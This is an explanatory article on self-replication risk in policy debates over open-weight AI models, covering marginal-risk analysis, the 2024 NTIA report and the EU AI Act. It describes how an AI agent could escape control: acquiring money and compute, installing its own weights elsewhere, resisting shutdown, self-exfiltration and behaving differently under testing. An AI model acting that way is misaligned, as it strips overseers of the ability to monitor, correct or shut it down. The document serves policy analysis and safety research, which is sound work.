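# Self-replication risk in policy debates over open-weight AI models

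## Open weights, self-replication and the idea of marginal risk

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Self-replication means an AI system making a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Since at least 2024, governments and AI companies have argued over whether a developer should publish the weights of a capable model if that model, or an altered version of it, might copy itself from machine to machine with nobody able to stop it.

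Most policy documents discuss self-replication under loss of control, the broader possibility that humans become unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science for governments, lists autonomous replication among seven capabilities that bear on loss of control, alongside deception, persuasion and the evasion of oversight. It also reports wide disagreement among experts. Some think loss of control could end in human extinction, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the problem first.

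### What publishing the weights changes

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training on many examples sets the weights, which hold what the model has learned. When a company keeps the weights private and offers access through a website or programming interface, every request passes through machines it controls. Publishing the weights gives up that control. It does not make the model open source in the usual sense, since most developers still keep the training data and code private.

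The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) set out three consequences of publishing a model's weights in its 2024 report on open weights, written under a presidential order. The first is that users can modify the model. They can fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data), compress it or merge it with another model, with far less skill and computing power than building one from scratch. The same techniques remove safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes attacks that used as few as ten unrelated training examples to defeat leading "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. One skilled team can do this and repost the modified model for people with no skill.

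The developer also cannot withdraw the model. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the files down, but anyone who already has them can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Flaws also last longer, because the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch, while a company that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once.

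The last consequence is that the developer cannot monitor use, though the extent of this depends on where the model runs. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, distinguish private hardware, general cloud services and companies that specialise in hosting models. Only the specialist hosts routinely know which model they are running, and a developer could make an arrangement with them. NTIA pointed out that large models are also more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal takedown request still has some effect. Neither check applies to a model small enough to run on someone's own equipment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists tools for tracing harmful models in circulation as a research priority, and Tse and colleagues find that existing tracing signals are harder to sustain in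 open models than in closed ones.

### What replication requires

The policy worry is about autonomous replication, in which a system keeps replicating over time, obtains its own computing power and money, and resists shutdown. This goes beyond copying files, which ordinary software does constantly. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave an early definition in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* that later writers still use. They asked how far a system can, unaided, make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights and supporting software on new machines and improve them, and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

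In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) arrange much the same requirements in ascending levels. In this literature, an agent is a model with software that lets it take actions such as running programs or using websites.

- At level 1 a human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts and computing power, and can end it by cutting them off.
- At level 2 the agent pays its own way. Its expected revenue R over some period has to cover its running costs C, so R ≥ C, where C includes failed attempts as well as servers and fees. It still depends on one host, and whoever controls the host can shut it down.
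- At level 3 it sets up copies elsewhere. The line of copies survives if new ones come into service faster than people take old ones down.
- At level 4 it also changes its methods and code as companies change their defences.

A model could therefore self-replicate in the narrow sense, by producing one working copy, and still be a long way from level 3.

Open release removes the need to steal a model's weights. A closed model sits on its developer's servers, so running a copy elsewhere requires a person or the model itself to get the weights out. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left this theft out of their definition because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a leak. An openly released model is in the same position as a leaked one from its first day. In tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026),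 some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from their own machine. Release also ends the company's role as gatekeeper, since it has no accounts to suspend or logs to read.

Publishing the weights leaves the other requirements for self-replication in place. A copy needs a machine with suitable processors and enough memory. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines that are both reachable and poorly defended is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, though they expect this to get easier as capable models shrink and the hardware spreads. Renting the hardware takes money and may require passing an identity check. The copy must then run, not just be stored on a disk, and survive attempts to remove it. Publishing the weights helps a little with the hardware, since anyone can work on compressing the model to fit cheaper machines, but it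 doesn't provide the money to rent them.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, distinguishes two kinds of release. If a developer publishes a dangerous model that needs people to operate it, people can keep running it on any unmonitored computing cluster. If the model can also acquire computing power and copy itself, finding the people who run it may not be enough to stop it.

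### Three routes to harm

Discussions of self-replicating AI conflate three quite different scenarios: unprompted escape, deliberate launch and drift. A precaution against one may do nothing to prevent another.

In an unprompted escape, a model copies itself without being asked. The usual explanation is misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers or users intended. A system with a conflicting goal might resist shutdown to keep pursuing it. Air and colleagues concede that current systems may have no lasting motivation to replicate, and they cite the UK AI Security Institute, which had reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations by the end of 2025. But they expect the pressure to replicate to grow, because developers now train agents for long tasks, and an agent does better at a long task if it stays running. To escape this way, a closed frontier model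 would have to get its weights out and find the specialised hardware that the largest models may need. An open-weight model faces only the hardware problem, often in a milder form.

In a deliberate launch, a person releases a replicating agent on purpose. Self-spreading malware is already routine, and Air and colleagues argue that criminals and state-aligned groups have reason to want a version that can find new weaknesses as it spreads. The motive need not be hostile. Bengio and colleagues mention people who believe that less human control over AI would be good, and others who grow attached to an AI system and want to lift its restrictions for ethical reasons. Qu and colleagues imagine someone releasing such an agent for profit or out of curiosity. This route hardly depends on the model's own tendencies, but it depends heavily on open weights, because the person needs a model that will not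 refuse and that no company can cut off.

Drift occurs when a user loses control of a modified model without anyone having planned it. Little has been written about it, so the scenario has to be inferred from separate sources. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training, so a firm that adapts an open-weight model may make it less safe without knowing. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that earns enough to support itself and keeps running after its operator loses interest or disappears. Both could happen together if, for example, a small business tuned a model to do freelance work, gave it a wallet and a cloud account, and stopped monitoring it. The original developer's safety tests would not have covered the modified model, because it did not exist when the developer ran them.

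### Marginal risk

Much of the argument over open weights is about marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds to what closed models and existing technology already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues built a framework around the idea in 2024, after finding that most studies of misuse did not clearly compare open models with these alternatives.

Suppose that scammers using closed chatbots and ready-made templates fool 1,000 people a month, and that the number rises to 1,020 after the release of an open-weight model. Even if the new model wrote half of the messages, its marginal risk is 20 victims a month, because scammers would have fooled the other 1,000 without it.

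NTIA adopted the comparison for its own report and set three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. The risk had to be greater for powerful models with open weights than for equally powerful closed ones. It also had to be greater than the risk from smaller models or from technology other than AI, such as search engines. Finally, it had to be a risk that future releases would add to that from open-weight models already in circulation, since restrictions work best on weights not yet released. NTIA also warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

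Marginal risk depends on the baseline used, and there is no agreed baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes companies measuring themselves against rivals' models, so the baseline shifts whenever a rival releases one. Total risk can then build up even if the increase from each release seems tolerable. If each of ten releases raises the total by 5 per cent, it ends up more than 60 per cent higher. Bengio and colleagues make the same objection about successive open releases.

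Marginal risk is harder to apply to self-replication than to misuse. Kapoor and colleagues defined it for intentional misuse, where one can ask what a scammer, for example, would have done without the model. The definition fits the deliberate launch of a self-replicating model well enough, but it does not fit unprompted escape or drift, which involve no wrongdoer whose alternatives one could examine.

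The baselines are also hard to define. The closest older technology is the computer worm, which spreads by itself but cannot work out a new way into each system. Closed models are an awkward baseline too. When Air and colleagues tested closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, the models could not transfer their own weights, so they installed copies of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some of a closed model's ability to spread AI therefore depends on someone else having published weights, so closed models are not a fully separate baseline.

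Twice as many scammers cause roughly twice as much fraud, but a population of self-replicating models grows only if new copies appear faster than people remove them, and otherwise dies out. A release that makes copying slightly easier might therefore change almost nothing, or it might turn a shrinking population into a growing one. Small-scale tests before release are a poor guide to which will happen. NTIA acknowledged the wider problem that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release.

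Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than proprietary release, and they promise to add it if such evidence appears. Their position has some merit, since misalignment can arise in training, whatever the developer later does with the weights, and the most capable models are closed. But a lack of evidence is weaker than a measurement showing no difference, and open release plainly removes the need to steal the weights, which a closed model's replication would require. Their own account of harmless fine-tuning eroding safety training also suggests that loss of control could come about through drift, a route much more open to users who hold the weights.

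### Four ways of treating the risk

Governments and developers deciding about open release have treated self-replication in four ways. Some have written about other dangers of open weights without mentioning it. Some have called it speculative and set it aside for lack of evidence. Others have named it in a law, code or company policy as a risk that developers should test for or estimate, without specifying what a bad result would mean for the weights. The strictest have made it a reason to withhold the weights.

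A policy that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 comes close to the strongest treatment. Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, for the business news outlet Yicai, that before publishing any model the company will test it without the guardrails that run on DeepSeek's own servers, because these are not included with the weights. Loss of control is one of four risks it will test for, and it will not release a model if the risk is unacceptable. Liu's account does not mention self-replication by name, an ambiguity common in such documents.

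A single document can also address loss of control in more than one way. Tse and colleagues leave it off their list of risks, but they recommend suspending the release of any model that crosses a red line, a level of risk that a developer must not accept. Their red lines come from an earlier framework and include loss of control.

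## The 2024 NTIA report: self-replication in a footnote

The NTIA report grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Biden told the Commerce Department, of which NTIA is part, to consult the public about powerful models with widely available weights and to report back with recommendations. NTIA published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024 and mentioned self-replication by name in an endnote to the glossary.

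### The order's definition

The order introduced the category of the dual-use foundation model. This is an AI model that learns from broad data, usually without human labelling, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. The order gave three examples of how a model might do so:

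- (A) by making it much easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- (B) by enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- (C) by permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

A model meets this definition even if its developer has added safeguards against the dangerous use, which users of open weights can remove.

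Clause C does not mention self-replication, and NTIA added the word when it annotated the clause in 2024. A model that copied itself openly from one rented server to the next could escape control without deceiving anyone, so on a literal reading the clause would not cover it. However, the words "such as" introduce the three examples, which leaves room for other dangers of the same kind.

### What commenters told NTIA

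NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in the Federal Register on 26 February, with comments due by 27 March. The notice did little to draw attention to loss of control. It quoted the order's definition but omitted the three examples, including the one on human control. Its background section attributed possible harms to misuse, failures of oversight and unclear accountability, and gave non-consensual intimate images and mass disinformation as examples. NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events.

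The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a Californian organisation that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, raised self-replication most directly. It used the term "self-exfiltration", meaning that an autonomous system copies its weights to a place where nobody can safely monitor or secure it. MIRI argued that future models may be safe to run only under strict security, which large developers may eventually learn to provide. It said that if those developers publish the weights, smaller or less careful organisations will run the same models, and some will be unable or unwilling to take the precautions.

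MIRI was therefore worried about containment. A model does not need to steal its weights once the developer has published them, but each running copy might still escape its operator's control. One careless operator could be enough for that to happen, and publishing the weights increases the number of operators.

MIRI conceded that current models probably could not exfiltrate themselves, and it counted outside researchers' need for access as a reason to make current models more open. Its concerns were future models and the weakness of testing. Users can extend a model's abilities after release with new prompting techniques, supporting software or fine-tuning, so a model that looks harmless at release might not stay harmless. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, and MIRI cited an early sign of this in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. It wanted developers to release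 weights only when they were confident that doing so would cause no significant harm.

OpenAI (2024), which kept its main models closed, took a middle position. Its internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, listed "autonomous operation" among the dangers the company tested for, along with cyberattacks, persuasion and weapons. OpenAI thought there was not yet enough evidence to rule out catastrophic risks in general or to be certain they were imminent. It proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more assess such risks before any release, and that tests of open-weight models include the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify them.

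OpenAI also suggested that society prepare for capabilities that will spread anyway. Its examples were screening orders for synthetic DNA and giving critical infrastructure operators early access to new models for cyber-defence. It offered no comparable measure against autonomous operation.

Other commenters wanted restrictions but did not base their case on self-replication. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) urged the government to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available and to improve its forecasts of when highly capable AI would arrive. Anthony Barrett, whose comment NTIA quoted several times, proposed staged release, in which a developer would first offer controlled access and publish the weights only after a period without substantial harm. Such a period would provide little evidence of what a modified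 copy might do with more permissions, the difficulty MIRI had raised.

On the other side, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, warned against regulating open models broadly "based on speculative risks". It was referring to risks in general, and it asked for more rigorous research into particular ones. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, compared the debate to earlier fights over encryption and predicted that restrictions would slow innovation without reducing risk. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a marginal-risk test, and NTIA found that commenters broadly agreed on that approach.

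### Endnote 7

NTIA copied the order's definition into its glossary and attached endnote 7 to clause C. NTIA began the note by calling the danger in the clause an "as-yet speculative risk". In the same sentence, it listed self-replication alongside the order's own deception and obfuscation as examples of how AI might escape control. NTIA thus read the clause more broadly than its wording required, while calling all of it speculative. "As-yet" implies that the label could change, but NTIA did not specify what evidence would change it.

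NTIA then said that, to cause harm, a system would probably need abilities beyond those known in current systems. It would also need more permissions and resources than people were then giving to AI. A system can meet one condition without the other, as when a highly capable agent is confined to a test environment or an incompetent one is given a credit card and administrator rights.

The next two sentences weaken the second condition. NTIA accepted that open models raise "unique considerations", because people who have the weights can remove superficial safeguards and deploy a model with more permissions, and in different settings, than its developer intended. By NTIA's own account, then, the main barrier to loss of control after open release is that the models are weak. This concession applies most directly to deliberate launch and to drift, because in both a person gives the model its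 permissions.

NTIA relied instead on the first condition. It wrote that agents able to act in the world could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own, which limited the harm they could do. According to the explainer it cited as evidence, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agents had played Minecraft successfully but were mostly too unreliable for real use, and researchers often set them narrow tasks such as booking flights. NTIA also cited a 2023 survey of research on agents and acknowledged that developers were still trying to make them more capable.

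Neither source was a test of self-replication. METR had run such a test in 2023, which gave the field its early definition, and MIRI had linked to it in its comment. Even so, the claim about agents was a fair description of mid-2024, and MIRI had conceded nearly the same thing. The claim was soon outdated. By 2026, Air and colleagues were reporting agents that installed working copies of open-weight models on other machines.

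NTIA ended the note by saying that it "cannot yet meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth" because work on agents was at such an early stage. This is the least convincing step, because weak agents are a good reason to think the harm is some way off but do not prevent anyone from analysing it. NTIA could have asked what an agent would need in order to rent a server, which companies could notice, and how publishing the model would change the answers. It did ask such questions about weapons that no model could yet help anyone build.

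### The space given to weapons and hacking

NTIA chose the first two of the three dangers in the order's definition, weapons and cyberattacks, as the public safety risks to examine. It gave each its own section.

On weapons, NTIA considered whether open models could act as laboratory assistants, and whether users could fine-tune them on specialist data. It also looked at biological design tools, which are models that help to design proteins or DNA. It cited the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), which had reported that less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model for DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on data about viruses that infect humans. NTIA then looked at the obstacles that remain after a person has the information, such as getting laboratory equipment, skill and materials. It found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with these tasks than the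 internet did.

NTIA's discussion of cyberattacks covered phishing, malware, automated discovery of software flaws and attacks on other AI models. There was some evidence of actual use, including a report that Meta's open-weight Llama 2 may have helped criminals steal employees' login details. NTIA still judged the marginal risk unclear, because attackers already had many free tools and might not bother to switch.

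NTIA also mentioned human control briefly in a passage on the benefits of openness for safety research. It warned that malicious actors could misuse models and so make "effective human control over highly capable AI systems" harder. It cited *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study of deceptive behaviour that survives safety training, and METR's guidance on how much users can improve a model after its original training. The warning covers only loss of control caused by malicious people and leaves out unprompted escape and drift.

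The other mention is in the chapter *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, which includes the summary of risks. NTIA listed questions there it could not answer, including whether open weights help safety research more than they introduce "new misuse or control risks". It did not define control risks.

The marginal-risk method may explain some of this imbalance. NTIA wanted to compare open models with closed ones, and if neither can replicate, there is no difference to measure. But NTIA also found no current uplift for biological weapons, and it analyzed that risk anyway. It had more to analyze there, including a RAND Corporation exercise in which people played attackers, and a clear set of physical steps between an idea and a weapon.

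### Collect, evaluate, act

NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the publication of weights, monitor the field and prepare to respond, or accept and even promote openness. It recommended monitoring. It judged that there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, so it advised against immediate restrictions but did not rule out later ones.

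NTIA's *Recommendations*, the chapter that sets out the monitoring scheme, has three steps. The first is to collect evidence. NTIA wanted audits of leading closed models, because what they can do is a good guide to what open models will do later. It also wanted the government to decide which models should undergo testing before their developers publish the weights. Officials would keep a portfolio of possible risks, "including unlikely risks", and attach three things to each one:

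- at least one leading indicator, a measurement that gives early warning;
- a threshold for each indicator;
- a set of possible responses if the indicator reaches the threshold.

One indicator NTIA suggested was the ability of AI agents to manipulate the external environment. This is the closest the scheme comes to self-replication, because an agent that copies itself has to operate computers other than its own. NTIA set no threshold for this ability and did not say how to measure it.

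The second step is to evaluate the evidence. Here NTIA introduced the idea of a policymaking runway, the time between when a capability appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open ones. NTIA considered restrictions most effective during that period, because once an open model has a capability, it may be impossible to remove it from circulation.

Commenters disagreed about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. The Center for AI Policy put it at about a year and a half. MIRI roughly estimated two years, based on the gap between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Unlearn.AI, a company that builds AI for clinical trials, estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, thought the gap was closing, since a model took about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but Llama 2 took only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said that no general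 estimate was possible.

These differences affect whether a restriction could take effect in time. Suppose that a closed model first shows that it can replicate on 1 January, that officials need six months to confirm the result, and that a restriction takes another eight months to come into force. If an open model with the same ability appears 18 months after the closed one, the restriction will have been in force for four months, but if it appears after eight months, the restriction will still be six months away. Officials would have less time if the ability were not detected immediately, and MIRI had argued that tests could miss it.

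NTIA also wanted better ways of deciding which models to watch. It treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside the order's definition, but noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion, beat the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks. A size threshold is especially poorly suited to self-replication risk because smaller models can run on more machines, so a capable small model might spread more easily than a large one while falling outside the definition.

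The third step is to act. NTIA thought the government should consider intervening when marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits. The government could then ban all distribution of a model, forbid publication of the weights while letting the public use a hosted version, or require hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. NTIA acknowledged that such measures would heavily burden the open-weight field and wanted "significant evidence of risk" before anyone imposed them. Where possible, it preferred to act later in the chain of harm, for example by controlling dangerous materials or strengthening the systems an attacker might target.

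All of this depended on officials who could run the tests and interpret the results. NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

### The weapons matrix

In an appendix, NTIA worked through one example, the risk that AI would enable more people in the United States to make and use a weapon. It used two indicators: the minimum expertise needed to make the weapon with a model's help, and where a person with that expertise could get the materials. NTIA listed responses for each combination.

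| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctoral degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
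| Specialist supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | No action |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | No action | No action |

In the table, "models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, for specific classes of model. "Materials" means restricting specific materials. "Fine-tuning" means security controls on fine-tuning closed models through their programming interfaces. For example, if a model enabled someone with a relevant master's degree to make a weapon from materials that anyone can buy, the government would consider restricting either the models or the materials.

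Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 cells and the only option in two. In both of those, the law already controls the materials heavily, which presumably leaves only the model to restrict. NTIA stressed that the matrix illustrated how decisions might work and that its thresholds were not proposals. Still, the matrix shows that NTIA could describe conditions for restricting weights over a danger it had not found in any current model.

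The same form could cover self-replication. One indicator might be how much human help an agent needs, from a skilled operator at every stage down to none. The other might be where it can get computing power, from data centres that check their customers' identities to poorly defended machines on the open internet. Identity checks on rented processors would then correspond to the controls on materials in NTIA's example.

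The matrix fits self-replication imperfectly. A single use of a weapon can do great harm, so it makes sense to ask whether anyone can make one. A matrix for self-replication would also need an estimate of how fast copies spread and how fast people remove them, which testing a single copy cannot provide.

### Dismissal or deferral

Endnote 7 is worded as a deferral. NTIA called the risk "as-yet" speculative and wrote that it could not "yet" discuss it, and its portfolio of unlikely risks could have included it. But NTIA set no threshold for self-replication, assigned no agency to monitor it and set no date to revisit it. It listed weapons, cybersecurity and the deception of humans as dangers for further research, but not self-replication. The government would therefore return to the risk only if future officials chose to add it to a scheme that had not yet been built, and President Donald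 Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025.

Supporters of open models welcomed the report. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, called it a careful assessment. He agreed with NTIA that concrete evidence did not support many arguments for restriction, and praised its plan to watch the field and adapt.

One early critic objected to the word "speculative". The critic pointed out that NTIA had written mainly about misuse, and that the risk from AI-assisted biological and other such weapons could fairly be called speculative too. NTIA's own finding that no current model gave more help than the internet supports this. The objection is weaker for cyberattacks, where criminals were already using AI, and it does not affect NTIA's judgement of the agents of 2024. But it does show that NTIA applied two standards, analysing one future danger at length and setting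 another aside because it lay in the future.

There is a good case for NTIA's caution about restrictions. A ban would have cut off much of the safety research that depends on access to weights, along with the evidence that NTIA hoped to collect. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. Developers in other countries could also have gone on publishing, and a self-replicating model from abroad would be just as dangerous. But in 2024 NTIA judged many American open models to be more advanced than most closed models from other countries, so an American restriction might at least have delayed the risk.

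NTIA could have accepted all of these arguments and still examined self-replication, since adding an entry to the portfolio would not have restricted any model. NTIA and MIRI both thought the models of the day were too weak to escape control, but they disagreed about who should carry the burden of proof for later ones. NTIA wanted significant evidence of danger before the government stopped a release, whereas MIRI wanted confidence in a model's safety before a developer went ahead. Because MIRI also held that no existing test could establish that a model lacked a dangerous ability, its rule, applied strictly, would have stopped the release of powerful models. NTIA's rule would have allowed their release until someone had shown that the models could replicate.

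## The EU AI Act: self-replication as a named systemic risk

The European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act, a binding law, on 13 June 2024, a few weeks before NTIA published its report. The Act's preamble lists self-replication among the dangers that the most capable models might pose, whereas NTIA put it in an endnote and called it speculative.

Recital 110, given in full on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, lists risks that "international approaches" had identified as needing attention. These include help with weapons and cyberattacks, control of physical systems, bias, disinformation, and models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". The recital lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" separately, which is unusual because most policy documents treat self-replication as part of loss of control. It also groups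 self-replication with training other models, which suggests that legislators were worried about AI systems multiplying, whatever their goals.

Recital 110 also lists factors that influence systemic risk, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools, how its developer releases it and "the potential to remove guardrails". All four matter for open-weight models. But legislators did not link these factors specifically to self-replication, and no article of the Act prohibits publishing a model that can copy itself.

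### How the phrase reached the Act

The wording goes back to voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to test new models before major public releases and to give significant attention to five topics, including the capacity of models to "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'".

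The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* followed in October. In it the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, described self-replication as a risk rather than a capacity and added the training of other models. EU negotiators used the G7's phrase in the *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023), a draft dated 6 December, the week they reached a political agreement on the Act. Its item on self-replication matches the final recital word for word.

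Legislators therefore seem to have adopted self-replication from an existing list rather than from their own study. They were also working fast. The Commission had proposed the Act almost two years before ChatGPT's release, and *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes how negotiators added the concept of systemic risk late in the drafting.

The G7 had asked companies only to devote attention to the listed risks "as appropriate". Even so, Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*, a news report on the code, presented it as tacit support for the controversial view that AI may threaten human existence. A few lines in a list are weak evidence for that reading. Biden's executive order, signed the same month, also named self-replication, though not in its definition of a dual-use foundation model. The order required companies developing such models to give the government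 the results of any safety tests they had run for self-replication.

### What a recital can do

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before an EU law's articles in which legislators give their reasons. They "do not bind on their own", according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to a later amendment, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 110 has practical force mainly through Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not list those risks.

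The European Commission could not fine a developer solely for ignoring recital 110. But it could find the developer's assessment under Article 55 inadequate for leaving out self-replication, and cite the recital to show that the omission was careless. The developer might reply that the recital only lists risks others had identified, and that the risk is negligible for its model. This defence seems available, but the developer would need evidence about the model.

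### Which models the rules cover

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 112*, an annotated copy of that recital, includes the definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general models. It must also affect the EU market significantly, through the model's reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, the businesses and users that build on a model.

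"Reasonably foreseeable" is a lower standard than the one NTIA set. It requires only that a sensible observer could foresee the harm, even if nobody has shown that it has happened or that current models can cause it. Carey calls the systemic risks of general models "speculative, diffuse", in contrast to the well-documented failures of financial markets. But a risk that is speculative in the sense that it has never occurred can still count under the Act. The tests by Air and colleagues make the copying easy to foresee. Showing that harm is foreseeable takes a further argument, because a copy sitting idle on a rented server has no negative effect on public safety.

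The reference to the most advanced models creates a different problem because it makes the category relative. Suppose the best models of 2026 can replicate themselves, and a developer publishes an open model with the same ability in 2029, when the best models can do far more. The developer could argue that its model no longer has high-impact capabilities, even though it could copy itself as well as the 2026 models could. The European Commission confirms in its FAQ that developers may contest classification with such evidence.

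Classification usually begins with computing power. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 111*, this total includes the main training run and any fine-tuning or generation of synthetic training data before deployment.

The level of this threshold has been disputed from the beginning. France considered it too low, according to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), and Agence Europe's *AI Act Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that Paris accepted the Act after securing regular updates of the figure. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany later pushed to raise it to ease the burden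 on local firms. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Training compute is a rough guide to a model's general ability but a poor guide to its ability to self-replicate, because smaller models can run on more machines. NTIA's parameter count had much the same flaw. Raising the compute threshold would therefore exempt more open models from testing without any evidence that they are worse at replicating.

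Article 51 partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII gives the criteria, which include the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use. The Commission states that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. This is the most promising route for covering a small open model that is good at copying itself. But someone would first have to notice that ability, and the Commission would have to find the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Tool use is also an awkward criterion for open-weight models, because each user decides which tools to connect.

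### The open-source exemption and the duties beyond it

In late 2023 the Council of the EU (2023) asked member states whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. Article 53(2) of the final Act exempts developers of these models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities and from writing documentation for companies that build on the models. Article 54(6) exempts those outside the EU from having to appoint a representative there.

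To qualify for the exemption, the developer must release the model under a free licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use. An open-weight model with a restrictive licence may fail this test. Even an exempt developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption, however open its licence. For self-replication the lost paperwork relief matters less than Article 55, because no developer below the systemic-risk line has to test for the danger at all, whether its model is open or closed. Above the line, the European Commission lists four additional duties:

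- The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.
- It must track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay.
- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against unauthorised access, theft and leaks.

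These duties make no exception for open weights, but the last two suit closed models better. The Commission counts "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as an incident that developers must report. That covers a closed model that copies itself off its developer's servers, and an open one that does so before release. Once the developer has published the weights, there is little left to steal or leak. If the model later copied itself between other people's computers, the developer would have to report it only if it led to a serious harm the Act lists, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer might never learn of it.

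Most people who modify an open model have no duties under these rules. The European Commission treats a modifier as a new provider, the Act's word for a responsible developer, only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Attacks that strip out safeguards use a tiny fraction of that. Tse and colleagues describe one that used ten training examples. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could argue that removing the safeguards had significantly changed the systemic risk. But under the ordinary reading, Article 55 doesn't cover someone who deliberately prepares a model to replicate, or a small firm that does so by accident.

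Carey identifies a related gap between models and systems. The Act's duties on systemic risk apply only to models, but a replicating agent is a system, made up of a model joined to software and tools. A system that causes systemic harm may escape meaningful oversight unless it is used in an area the Act treats as high-risk, such as employment or law enforcement. Carey also objects that the Act leaves companies to decide much of what systemic risk means. This objection is especially relevant to self-replication, because recital 110 names it without describing a test or a level of ability that should cause concern.

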